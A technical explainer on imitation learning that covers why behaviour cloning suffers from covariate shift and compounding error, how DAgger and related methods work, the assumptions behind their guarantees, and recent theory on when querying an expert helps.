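# Interactive imitation learning (DAgger) and why many real tasks cannot use it

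## Why copying recorded behaviour goes wrong

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from examples of someone else doing it. This suits tasks that people can perform but find hard to write down as rules, such as driving a car or gripping a wet cup. The simplest form copies recorded behaviour. Systems trained this way tend to go wrong because their small errors lead them into situations that the recordings do not contain. The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger involves running the partly trained system, asking the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and training it again with the answers included. This requires an expert who can answer and permission to let an unfinished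 system act, and many real tasks lack one or the other.

### The setting

These tasks are chains of decisions. At each step the learner receives a state, a description of its current situation (for a car, the camera image and the speed), and picks an action, such as a steering angle. The action helps determine the next state. The expert is the person or program whose behaviour the learner is meant to copy. A policy is the rule that a learner or an expert uses to pick an action in each state. A demonstration is a recording of one run by the expert, with each state in order and the action the expert took there. The horizon, written T, is the number of decisions in one run. A car that adjusts its steering ten times a second has a horizon of 600 for one minute of driving.

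Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of the expert's actions from a fixed set of demonstrations. The programmer breaks the recorded runs into separate state-action pairs, shuffles them, and adjusts the policy's parameters until the average loss over all pairs is small (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). For a steering angle, the loss is usually the squared difference between the policy's angle and the expert's. For a choice among a few discrete actions, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the policy gives the expert's action.

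The same recipe trains programs to label photographs. The shuffling does no harm there because labelling one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next, whereas a steering command does affect the next image.

### A car drifts from the lane centre

Suppose a policy has learned from many hours of careful human driving on straight roads. The driver kept to the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded image shows the lane markings in about the same place, and nearly every recorded steering angle is close to zero. The policy reproduces this well, but like any fitted function it sometimes makes small errors. Suppose it steers a little too far to the right and leaves the car pointing one degree off the line of the road. At 20 metres per second, the car then moves about 35 centimetres sideways every second.

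A human driver would see the lane markings shift and steer back. The recordings contain almost no such corrections because the driver rarely needed to make one. The policy therefore has to extrapolate from images in which the right action was to hold the wheel straight, and it may well do the same here. A second later, the view differs more from the recordings and the policy's output is less reliable. If the car had 85 centimetres to spare on that side, it crosses the marking about two and a half seconds after the original error, in a state for which there is no recorded example.

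Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, describes this happening in a racing video game, where a linear regression learned from a person's driving to turn screen images into steering angles. The learned driver failed three or four times per lap. Bagnell rules out the usual explanations. The linear model was adequate for the task. It was not overfitting, because its error on held-out data (recordings not used in training) was close to its error on the training data. More recordings did not fix the problem either, and the learner still fell off the track several times per lap however many it had. Dean Pomerleau had met the same problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van.

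Bagnell argues that recordings can't cover every situation that could arise because the set of possible images is far too large, and that a model of limited capacity may be unable to handle all of them anyway. A reasonable goal is for the model to do well on the states it will actually meet.

### Low error on the wrong states

The states a policy meets depend on the policy itself. A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs when that policy acts, averaged over the T steps of a run. Behaviour cloning makes the error small under the expert's state distribution, but success depends on the error under the learner's own. The difference between these two distributions is called covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input). Compounding error is the growth of total error over a run because early mistakes lead the learner to unfamiliar states.

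Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal the gap, because those also come from the expert. For a complicated task, nobody can calculate it in advance either. Ross and colleagues point out that when we don't know how the environment works, the only way to learn about a policy's state distribution is to run the policy. The problem also arises outside driving. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other physical systems, gives the example of a robot whose grasp is slightly misaligned, which may then see things that no demonstration showed.

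Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) showed in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that low held-out error can be a poor predictor of how well a model drives. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, varying the amount of data, the network depth and the training method, and then let the networks drive. Among the half of the networks with the lowest prediction error, in a town absent from the training data, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips was 0.39 in absolute value, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation. Two of the models had similar errors on recorded data, but one crashed in every trial, typically by mistiming a turn or turning the wrong way, while the other completed most of its trips.

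The correlation rose to 0.54 when the researchers used held-out recordings in which they had disturbed the steering, and to 0.77 when they added images from two cameras facing left and right. Both changes add views away from the expert's usual line, where covariate shift would be expected to cause trouble. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), a study of a driving network, the basic version of the network made smaller errors on 10,000 held-out examples than the full version, even though the full version drove far better.

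Much stronger models still have this problem. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of them had scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark that judges short driving plans made at or near positions a human driver reached, and 86 to 95% of their plans for turns succeeded there. When all six models drove by themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed 36% of turns on average, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

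Small errors in heading could make the car fail a turn. Rotating the car by four degrees at the entry to the junction, toward the given model's weaker side, made the model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres made almost no difference.

Covariate shift explains only part of the gap between recorded tests and real driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists other causes: recorded tests often penalise a manoeuvre that differs from the driver's but is equally good, other road users in a recording do not react, and simulator results depend on the controller that turns plans into motion. One comparison by Gao and colleagues avoids most of these objections because it keeps the model and the metric fixed and changes only the states. One model's plans left a one-metre corridor around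 the human path in 2 to 3% of frames when they started from the human driver's positions inside a junction, and in 12% when they started from positions the model had reached by its own driving. Part of that rise occurs because a car that is already off the path starts nearer the edge of the corridor.

Tests on recorded driving have also improved. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results on NAVSIM with results from a simulator in which the models drive, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 for a safety-aware score. However, the sample was eight methods, and ranking models is easier than finding out whether any of them can drive. The four models with NAVSIM scores in *LaWanle* are within about three points of one another on the benchmark's newer version, but they pass between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator.

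### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how fast the damage can grow with the horizon. Let every step of a task cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of a run under policy π, with π* for the expert's policy. Let e be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the expert's state distribution. Then

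J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²e.

If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the extra cost would be at most Te. The second factor of T comes from what follows a mistake. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give a short informal derivation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. With a constant error rate, the first mistake falls on step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1). If the learner is lost from then on, it loses that step and every later one, T − t + 1 in total. Multiplying the probability by the number of steps lost and adding up over all t gives a sum that is at most T²e, and also at most T because a run has only T steps.

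Matti Kääriäinen worked out an exact case in 2006, for a program that labels a sequence with zeros and ones. The program predicts each label from the current observation and the label before it. During training the label before it is always the correct one, but in use it is the program's own last output, which may be wrong. Suppose that a wrong previous label makes the next one wrong too, unless a fresh error, of probability e, happens to flip it back. The chance of a wrong label at step i is then (1 − (1 − 2e)^i)/2, and summing over the whole sequence gives the expected number of mistakes:

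T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1)]/(4e) + 1/2.

With T = 100 and e = 0.001, the program is right 99.9% of the time when its input is right. The term (1 − 2e)^(T+1) is then 0.998^101, or about 0.817. The fraction is 0.183/0.004, or about 45.77, so the expected total is 50 − 45.77 + 0.5, or about 4.7 mistakes. If errors did not spread, the expected total would be 0.1.

| Horizon T (e = 0.001) | Errors do not spread (Te) | Kääriäinen's sequence | Upper bound (T²e) |
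|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

The number of mistakes grows almost a hundredfold when the sequence lengthens from 10 steps to 100, but only sixtyfold from 100 to 1,000. Kääriäinen explained why in a comment under *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, a blog post by John Langford. The count is roughly eT²/2 for short sequences, but in long ones the errors begin to cancel out and the count approaches T/2, the same as guessing.

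The T²e bound is a worst case. A policy reaches it only by making all its errors on the first decision. An average error rate of e over T steps allows it to go wrong there with probability Te, and if no later action can repair the damage, the run has a cost of T, which gives an expected cost of T²e. Ross and Bagnell gave an imitation problem whose cost has this form, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. But their example starts from a given policy with error rate e, and behaviour cloning need not produce that policy. Rajaraman and colleagues observe that, on the same example, cloning does exactly as well as the expert after a single demonstration. Bagnell's statement that mistakes of order T²e are "the best we can hope for" is therefore true of the guarantee, but a cloned policy may do better.

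Cloning often works in practice. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that practitioners have reported this, and describes the easiest case, in which the learner's model can represent the expert's policy exactly and data are unlimited. There e falls to zero, so its product with T² is also zero. Cloning can also work where mistakes are easy to correct. In one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, four policies passed 87 to 91% of straight stretches of road but only 33 to 56% of equally long turns, because a car that drifted on a straight usually steered back. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions that when methods with a responsive expert beat cloning in experiments, the advantage may have causes other than the length of the horizon.

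### Three kinds of access

What a learner can do about covariate shift depends on what it has access to during training. At minimum it has only recordings, which are all that behaviour cloning needs. In that case it never acts before deployment, so anything it knows about recovering from mistakes has to come from the demonstrations or from assumptions its designers build in.

A learner may also have an environment to practise in, such as a simulator or a robot in a padded room. It can then observe where its actions lead, but not what the expert would have done there. Santana describes one way to use such practice, in which a second model learns to distinguish the learner's runs from the expert's and rewards the learner for runs it cannot tell apart from the expert's. This takes a great deal of trial and error, which is slow in simulation and can be dangerous on a physical machine. Rajaraman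 and colleagues study an idealised version in which the learner is given the exact probability that each action leads to each next state, so it can compute a policy's consequences without trying it.

Finally, an expert may be available to answer questions during training. An expert query is a request for the expert's action in a state that the learner has reached in its own runs, and interactive imitation learning is imitation learning that uses such queries. For the drifting car, the expert can provide a steering angle missing from the recordings, for the moment when the car is 35 centimetres off centre and pointing the wrong way. The expert has to keep providing angles for as long as the learner keeps reaching new states.

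## How DAgger works and what its guarantee assumes

The learner reaches new states as its policy changes, so training with expert queries has to alternate between acting and learning. Three earlier methods did this, but each had a drawback that limited its use on long tasks or physical machines.

### The forerunners

Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010 together with their quadratic bound, trains a separate policy for each of the T steps. The first policy learns from the expert's action at the first step. To train policy k, the learner runs the k − 1 finished policies in order, and the expert's action at step k becomes the training example. Each policy is therefore trained on the same distribution of states it encounters in use, and if an early policy makes a mistake, the later ones learn from how the expert recovers. One minute of driving, with a horizon of 600, takes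 600 policies. Ross and colleagues add that training cannot stop early, because every step needs its own policy.

*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) presents SEARN, a method for programs that build a complex output piece by piece, such as a part-of-speech tag for every word in a sentence. SEARN starts with a policy that looks up the correct tags and gradually replaces it with learned classifiers. In each round, the program runs its current policy over the training sentences. At every word, it tries each possible tag, lets the current policy finish the sentence, and records the resulting loss. It then trains a classifier to choose the tag that leads to the lowest loss. The next round's policy uses this classifier with a small probability β at each step and the old policy otherwise.

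The theorem for SEARN sets β to 1/T³ and the number of rounds to 2T³ ln T, which is about 9.2 million for T = 100. Daumé and colleagues call these values pessimistic and choose β on separate development data instead. A harder problem for robotics is that the program must return to the same state once for every action it tries. This is easy when the task is processing a sentence, but somebody would have to put a car back in the same position at the same speed for each steering angle. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) note that such resets are often infeasible in the physical world, and that the expert might have to give a prohibitive number of demonstrations.

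SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), also from the 2010 paper, applies gradual mixing to imitation learning and needs no resets. At first the expert makes every decision. In round n, a new policy learns the expert's actions in the states that the current mixture reaches. It then takes over a fraction α(1 − α)^(n−1) of all decisions from the expert, where α is a small constant. At the end the expert drops out, and the finished learner picks one of its trained policies at random at every step.

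This gives the oldest policies the most influence. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the policy from round 1 makes about 11% of the decisions and the policy from round 20 makes 1.5%. Ross and colleagues warn that some policies in the mixture are worse than others and that the resulting controller may be unstable. The theory also requires on the order of T² log T rounds.

### The algorithm

DAgger keeps all the data and trains a single policy on it. In the version below, which follows Ross and colleagues, π* is the expert's policy, π̂ᵢ is the learner's policy in round i, and D is the growing dataset.

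```
D ← empty
π̂₁ ← any policy
for i = 1 to N:
    πᵢ ← at each step, the expert's action with probability βᵢ,
         otherwise the action of π̂ᵢ
    run πᵢ for T steps, one or more times, and record the states
    ask the expert for its action in every recorded state
    add these (state, expert's action) pairs to D
    π̂ᵢ₊₁ ← the policy that best fits all of D
return the π̂ᵢ that does best on validation
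```

In the simplest version, β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. The expert chooses every action in round 1, so the pairs added to D are ordinary demonstrations. Training on them gives π̂₂, a behaviour-cloned policy.

In round 2, π̂₂ drives the car. Suppose the run lasts one minute and the car starts to drift after ten seconds. The algorithm records the expert's steering angle for every state but does not carry it out, so the car keeps moving towards the marking. The expert's answers change from a slight correction at 10 centimetres off centre to a firm one at 80. At the end of the run, D contains 600 pairs from the expert's driving and 600 from the learner's. The next policy, π̂₃, learns from all 1,200. If it corrects too hard and the car swings to the other side, round 3 will collect the expert's answers for those states.

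Keeping the old data stops the learner from forgetting how to handle earlier situations, as Bagnell points out. It also steadies training, because each new run makes up a smaller share of D. With one run per round, the newest run is half of D in round 2 but only 2% in round 50. The lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues, 2025) give this shrinking share as the reason learning should eventually settle down.

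The guarantee holds for the policy with the lowest loss on the states that it reaches itself, which may not be the last policy trained. Finding it requires running each candidate and comparing its actions with the expert's on those runs. Scoring a candidate on runs it did not produce would repeat the error of judging a cloned policy by held-out demonstrations. Ross and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds for a learner that picks one of the N policies at random before each run and uses it for the whole run. In practice, Bagnell advises, taking the last policy is often simplest and good enough.

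### Why the expert's share must fade

The mixing weight β compensates for poor early policies. A learner with little training may spend most of a run stuck in states that a better policy would never visit, and the expert's answers there will be of little use later. If the expert makes some of the decisions, the run gets further and reaches more varied states.

However, the finished learner will act alone, and it will not reach the same states as in a mixed run, where the expert makes some of the decisions. If the expert makes each decision with probability β, the chance that a run of T steps contains no expert decision is (1 − β)^T. For T = 100, this is about 37% when β is 0.01 and about 0.003% when β is 0.1. Ross and colleagues prove that the state distributions of the mixture and the learner differ by at most 2Tβ, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states.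 This measure cannot exceed 2, so the bound is informative only when β is below 1/T.

Ross and colleagues require the average of β, the expert's share, to tend to zero over all rounds. A weight that starts at 1 and halves every round falls below 1/100 in round 8. One that shrinks by a tenth each round takes until round 45, and most of the data collected before then comes from runs that the expert has influenced. Ross and colleagues report that dropping the expert's share to zero after the first round often works best. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, point out that mixing is impossible when a person is shown a slowed-down video of the run, because the run is already over.

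### From training loss to total cost

The proof treats training as a game from online learning, the branch of machine learning in which data arrive in rounds and may depend on the learner's earlier choices. In each round the learner commits to a policy, a loss function arrives, and the learner pays the loss of the policy it chose. In DAgger, the loss function for round i is

ℓᵢ(π) = the average disagreement between π and the expert over the states visited in round i.

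The loss function ℓᵢ gives a score to every policy, including those that have never run. The learner's own loss is ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ). When β is zero, this is the error of π̂ᵢ on the states it visits itself, which behaviour cloning never measures.

Retraining on all earlier data is a standard strategy for such games, and its name is Follow-The-Leader: choose the policy whose total loss over all past rounds is lowest. The quality of a strategy depends on its regret, which is the average loss it paid minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight:

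(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ_N.

A strategy is "no-regret" if γ_N tends to zero as the number of rounds N grows.

Follow-The-Leader does not always have this property. Imagine a learner with only two policies, where running either one leads to states in which that policy is always wrong and the other is always right. Each run makes the policy that produced it look worse and the other look better, so the learner keeps switching between them forever. Its loss is 1 in every round, although either policy would have averaged about 1/2 over the same rounds.

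A strongly convex loss rules this out. Such a loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, as squared error does for a linear policy with a penalty on large parameters. One more round of data then moves the best policy only slightly, and γ_N shrinks roughly like 1/N. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption, though common, is stronger than the ones behind SEARN and SMILe. Osa and colleagues explain that any no-regret method, such as gradient descent on each new batch, has the same guarantee, so aggregating the data is not essential. Bagnell notes that formal results exist only for settings such as linear predictors and kernel machines, not deep neural networks, but that DAgger has worked remarkably well beyond those settings.

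Let e_N be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. If regret is at most γ_N, the learner's average loss is at most e_N + γ_N. At least one of the N policies must have a loss at or below that average, so it disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction e_N + γ_N of the states it reaches itself.

The argument so far assumes the learner knows its exact average loss in each round, which would take unlimited runs. With m runs per round, Ross and colleagues add a sampling error of at most ℓ_max √(2 ln(1/δ)/(mN)), where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If the loss is at most 1, limiting this error to 0.01 per step with a 5% chance of failure takes about 60,000 runs in total (mN). That is a worst-case figure, and their learner in a racing game stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

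To turn disagreement into cost, the proof uses recoverability, written u. This is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost of a run if the expert acts from then on. Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost of the rest of the run when action a comes first in state s and the expert makes every later decision. Then u is a number such that

Q(s, a) − Q(s, π*(s)) ≤ u

for every action a and every state s that the learner can reach.

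Consider a series of imagined runs in which the learner makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. For t = 0 the expected cost is J(π*), and for t = T it is J(π). Each increase of t by one hands a single decision from the expert to the learner, in a state that the learner has reached by itself, and the expert still completes the run. The change adds at most u, and it adds nothing when the two would have chosen the same action. If e is the probability of disagreement, averaged over the learner's own states, the T changes together add at most uTe:

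J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTe.

After enough rounds, e is about e_N for the policy that DAgger returns. The remaining regret of roughly 1/N is also multiplied by uT, so the number of rounds has to grow at least in proportion to uT.

### How much depends on recovery

With T = 100, e = 0.001 and u = 2, the extra cost is at most 100 × 0.001 × 2 = 0.2. The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning gives 10 for the same T and e. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because e is the error on the expert's states in the quadratic bound but the error on the learner's states in DAgger's bound, and the learner's states may include situations that are harder to get right.

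The advantage also shrinks as mistakes become harder to repair. At u = 10 the bound is 1, and at u = 100, where one mistake can ruin the entire run, it is 10, the same as the quadratic bound. Bagnell and colleagues compare walking across a flat field with walking along a mountain ridge. The walker may misstep equally often in both places, but a misstep does almost no harm on the field and may be fatal on the ridge.

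In the favourable case that Ross and colleagues describe, the expert can return within a few steps to the kind of state it would normally be in. So u depends on the expert as well as the task. A rally driver, for example, can recover from a skid that would put most drivers in a ditch. If a run is scored only by the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, because there are no more disagreements once the expert takes over.

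Since u describes the worst action in any reachable state, the bound can be far too pessimistic. The exact sum uses the cost of the mistakes the learner actually makes. On a mountain road, for example, u is large even if the learner errs only by drifting away from the drop.

DAgger does not use these costs in training, however, and counts every disagreement equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) shows how this can go wrong, using the example of a road beside a cliff. If the expert can do no better than hold the wheel straight once the car has gone over the edge, a policy that drives straight off the cliff will agree with the expert nearly all the time. The paper's alternative, AggreVaTe, lets the learner run until a random moment, tries one action, and has the expert finish the run. It then trains the policy on the total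 cost that follows instead of on agreement. Each run gives one training example where DAgger gets T, and the method can still fail when the expert prefers a narrow road between two cliffs and no policy available to the learner could stay on it.

### Best in hindsight may not be good

The guarantee compares the learner with the best policy its model can represent, judged on the states that came up in training. If the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, that best policy makes no errors and e_N is zero. Otherwise e_N may be large. According to Bagnell, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard to solve, or one of the policies matches the expert with only about Te errors over the run.

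Laskey and colleagues object that a low loss on those states may be a poor guide to success at the task. They imagine a racing car that comes to a fork between a paved road and a muddy track full of obstacles. A poor first policy takes the track. The expert marks that decision as wrong but then advises on how best to drive on mud, and the learner soon agrees with nearly all of this advice. Its regret is low, but it loses the race. The bound still holds, because a single wrong decision per run means e = 1/T, so uTe equals u, the full penalty for taking the wrong road.

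Their Theorem 5.1 gives a counterexample in which learning from plain demonstrations leads to the best available policy, but DAgger may never find it. The task has three decisions, each left or right, on a branching path. The learner can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". At the first fork, the expert goes left. Going left there leads to the left branch with probability 3/4 and to the right branch with probability 1/4. Going right always leads to the right branch. After the fork, the expert goes left on the left branch and right on the right branch.

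"Always left" is the better policy. It disagrees with the expert only in runs where chance diverts it, and then twice, for an average of 0.5 mistakes per run. "Always right" makes exactly one mistake per run, at the fork. Neither policy depends on the state, so training amounts to a majority vote over all the expert's recorded actions. A demonstration contains 2.5 left actions and 0.5 right actions on average, so behaviour cloning selects "always left" once it has enough demonstrations.

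DAgger starts from a limited number of demonstrations, m. If chance diverted more than three quarters of them, right has the majority and the learner begins with "always right". From then on every run takes the right branch, and the expert's answers are left, right, right. Each run adds two votes for right and one for left, so the learner never changes its mind, however long training continues. (The proof sets β to zero, though Laskey and colleagues say that it extends to mixed runs.)

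The probability of this depends on m. It is 1/4 with one starting demonstration and about 1 in 2,400 with ten, so the example gives no reason to expect frequent failures after a reasonable start. It does prove that more rounds of DAgger cannot always make up for a bad start, though more demonstrations would have done so here.

DAgger's guarantee still holds. In the states that the trapped learner visits, "always right" disagrees with the expert a third of the time and "always left" disagrees two thirds of the time, so the learner has found the best policy in hindsight. If the cost is the number of disagreements, then T = 3, e = 1/3 and u = 1, and the bound allows one mistake per run, which is how many the learner makes.

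Laskey and colleagues name two remedies. The first is to train on the value of actions, as AggreVaTe does, but this requires a reward signal that is informative enough during each run. The second is to use a more expressive model. A learner that could tell the three decisions apart would copy the expert at each one and avoid the trap, but such a model may need more data than learning from plain demonstrations would.

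### Five conditions

DAgger's protocol and proof depend on five conditions: the learner is allowed to run, the expert is reachable, the labels are reliable, mistakes are recoverable, and the learner can copy the expert's answers. This list is an interpretation rather than an established classification, and Ross and colleagues do not present the assumptions this way. It omits the no-regret requirement because engineers can choose their training method, whereas the five conditions depend mostly on the task and the expert. DAgger cannot run if either of the first two conditions fails. If one of the others fails, it can still run, but the guarantee may be of little use.

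Permission to run the learner matters because an unfinished policy controls the system from the second round on. Its mistakes have real consequences because the expert's corrections are recorded in the dataset but not carried out. In the racing game that Ross and colleagues used, a kart that falls off the track is returned to the centre, but a real car that leaves a mountain road can't be reset this way. Mixing in the expert offers little protection because the expert acts at random, with probability β, and may not be in control at the dangerous moment. A safety driver can prevent a crash by taking the wheel, but the driver then controls the rest of the run, so the states that the learner would have reached never enter the dataset.

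According to the lecture slides *Interactive Imitation Learning*, DAgger's key assumption is that an expert can answer for any state at any time during training. Recordings don't satisfy this assumption because a hospital might own thousands of videos of operations by a retired surgeon but be unable to ask what that surgeon would have done after a slip by the learner. Even when an expert is available, twenty rounds of one-minute runs, at ten decisions a second, require 12,000 answers. One way to avoid this work is to use a program as the expert. The slides describe an off-road racing car that learned from a planning program, which had expensive sensors and plenty of computing power during training, while the learner had only cheap sensors.

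The labels also have to be reliable. The proof treats the expert as a fixed rule that gives, for each state, the action the expert would take there. People may find this hard to do for a run they are not controlling. Laskey and colleagues note that a person who labels a run afterwards never sees the effect of a suggested action and has to predict how the world would have responded. For example, a driving instructor might watch the learner's car on a screen and label the run by turning a wheel that doesn't control the car. An instructor who was driving would steer, feel the car respond and ease off. Without that response, the instructor would turn the wheel further, and the learner would learn to oversteer. Random errors tend to average out over many examples, but the learner will copy a consistent error. The training loss cannot reveal it, because it measures agreement with the labels.

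Mistakes are recoverable when u is small compared with T. A robot that knocks over a wooden block while stacking can pick it up again and lose only a few steps. If the robot is stacking wine glasses, the first serious mistake ends the task, and labels from after the breakage can't help repair it. Labels from just before the mistake may still teach the robot to avoid it, but the robot has to be almost perfect in those few states, and the bound is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

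Finally, some policy that the learner can represent must agree with the expert in nearly all the states that come up in training. DAgger makes this harder than cloning does, because the learner has to copy the expert's recoveries as well as its ordinary behaviour. Laskey and colleagues observe that recoveries may involve complex actions that never occur when the expert performs the task. A more expressive model can help with complex actions, but not with missing information. Suppose the expert checks the mirror before changing lanes and the learner has only a forward camera. The expert may then give different answers for the same image, depending on a car that the learner cannot see. More rounds of training will teach the learner how often the expert changes lanes in such a situation, but not how to tell when the next lane is free.

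## What theory says about when an expert must be asked

The bounds in the previous section assume an error rate e for the learner without explaining its cause. If the learner has seen too few demonstrations, more of them will lower e, and no expert needs to be available to answer queries. If its model cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour, more demonstrations may not help. Theoretical work since 2021 has separated these cases, with conclusions that seem to conflict. One theorem states that expert queries have no general advantage over behaviour cloning, while another states that a cloned policy's errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. The theorems make different assumptions about the learner's model, the demonstrations and the actions.

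### Three regimes

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* classifies tasks by whether the expert is realizable, meaning the learner's model can represent the expert's policy exactly, and by whether the demonstrations cover the states the learner will reach. The paper measures coverage by C, the largest ratio between the learner's probability of being in a state and the expert's. If the learner spends 5% of its time close to the lane marking and the expert spends 1% there, the ratio for that state is 5. If the expert never goes there, C is infinite.

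The analysis assumes unlimited demonstrations, so any remaining error comes from the limits of the model. In the easy regime, the expert is realizable, and cloning drives e to zero. In the hard regime, the expert is not realizable and C is infinite, so the learner reaches states that even unlimited demonstrations don't include. Without an expert to ask, the worst-case bound is quadratic, T²e. DAgger improves the bound to uTe, where u is recoverability.

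In the middle case, which the paper calls the Goldilocks regime, the expert is not realizable but C is finite. Cloning's extra cost is then at most the smaller of TCue and T²e. On the expert's states, the learner errs with probability e and each error adds at most u, so the average extra cost per step is at most ue. The learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, so its extra cost on its own states averages at most Cue per step, or TCue over the run. With T = 100, e = 0.001 and u = 2, a coverage ratio of C = 5 limits the extra cost to 1, compared with 0.2 for DAgger and 10 for the quadratic bound. At C = 50, TCue and the quadratic bound are both 10.

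The paper gives the example of a drone learning to fly through a forest. The pilot's demonstrations show how to escape a near miss only if the pilot sometimes strays too close to the trees and recovers. The paper shows that in this middle regime a simulator can replace the expert, through a family of methods called ALICE that give more weight to the demonstrations most like the learner's own states. The paper suggests that such tasks are fairly common in practice, but calls this speculation.

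Many standard benchmarks are easy for plain cloning. With 25 expert runs, it scored the maximum of 500 on CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, it scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496. Its weakest result of the seven was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where it scored 3,353 against the expert's 4,186, with a wide spread between runs. Good scores on these tasks are therefore little evidence that a new method addresses compounding error, because plain cloning also does well on them.

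Real driving has features that the benchmarks lack. Suppose a driving policy receives its own previous action as an input. In recorded driving, a car that was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so repeating the previous action is a very accurate rule. But when the learner brakes by mistake, the same rule keeps it braking. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* attributes this failure to covariate shift. It rejects other researchers' description of the problem as a confusion of cause and effect, because the learner observes all the relevant variables and would find the right rule with enough varied data and a flexible enough model. On this account, the average error e is small, but the errors occur at the few moments when the action should change, and each one makes the next more likely.

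### How many demonstrations cloning needs

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* works out how fast the extra cost falls as the number of demonstrations, n, grows when the expert is realizable. Suppose the learner chooses among M candidate policies, including the expert's. Let R be the largest possible total cost of a run, which equals T if every step can cost up to 1. The result depends on ln M, which is about 10 for 22,000 candidates.

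The older analysis first bounds the error rate e on the expert's states by about (ln M)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and then bounds the extra cost by RTe. Together, these give a bound of RT(ln M)/n, which grows with the square of the horizon T when R = T. Neither bound can be improved by itself, but their worst cases cannot occur together.

Let q be the share of the expert's runs in which the learner would disagree with the expert at least once. The error rate e reaches q only if the learner is wrong at every step of those runs. But the bound RTe is accurate only if each of those runs contains a single disagreement, which makes e equal to q/T. Multiplying the two worst cases therefore counts a factor of T that no policy can produce.

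A more direct argument does not use e. Until the first disagreement, the learner and the expert produce the same run, so the probability q that a disagreement ever occurs is the same whichever of them is in control. Covariate shift starts only after that point, and whatever follows adds at most R to the cost, so the extra cost is at most Rq.

It remains to bound q. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a share q of runs matches the expert in all n demonstrations with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at most exp(−qn). The chance that any of M such policies does so is at most M exp(−qn), which is small once q is somewhat larger than (ln M)/n. The learned policy then performs worse than the expert by about R(ln M)/n.

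This short version assumes deterministic policies and a learner that fits every demonstration perfectly. The paper's theorem concerns log loss, the −ln p described earlier for discrete actions. Adding −ln p over a whole run gives −ln of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's full sequence of actions, so training fits whole runs and not just separate steps. With log loss, if the optimiser stops slightly short of the best fit, the guarantee weakens but the factor of T does not return. That factor can return if the learner only counts wrong actions.

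The table compares the bounds for T = R = 100, u = 1 and ln M = 10, without constants. For DAgger, n is the number of runs that the expert labels.

| Method | Bound | Value | Runs needed for an extra cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, older analysis | RT(ln M)/n | 100,000/n | 20,000 |
| DAgger | uT(ln M)/n | 1,000/n | 200 |
| Cloning with log loss | R(ln M)/n | 1,000/n | 200 |

DAgger's hundredfold advantage in the first two rows came from the analysis of cloning, and it disappears in the third row. With u = 10, the DAgger bound would be ten times higher and the log-loss bound would not change. If a run can only succeed or fail, R is 1 and the log-loss bound is 10/n at any horizon.

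The paper proves that on some tasks every method, interactive or not, has an extra cost of at least a constant times T/n, so no interactive method can do better than this in general. This holds even with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1. As a simple example of the same form, suppose that one run in n takes place in fog, where the expert always uses the same one of two headlight settings, and each step with the wrong setting costs 1. The learner cannot cause fog, so it meets fog no more often in its own runs than in the demonstrations. There is a 37% chance that n runs contain no fog, and a learner that has to guess is wrong half the time. Its expected extra cost is therefore about 0.18 × T/n, whether or not it could ask the expert during those runs.

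Deliberate exploration can change this. If the learner could drive to a foggy valley and ask the expert there, one answer would be enough. The paper constructs such a task, where a learner that seeks out an informative state quickly identifies the expert's policy. DAgger doesn't benefit, because it asks only in states its current policy visits.

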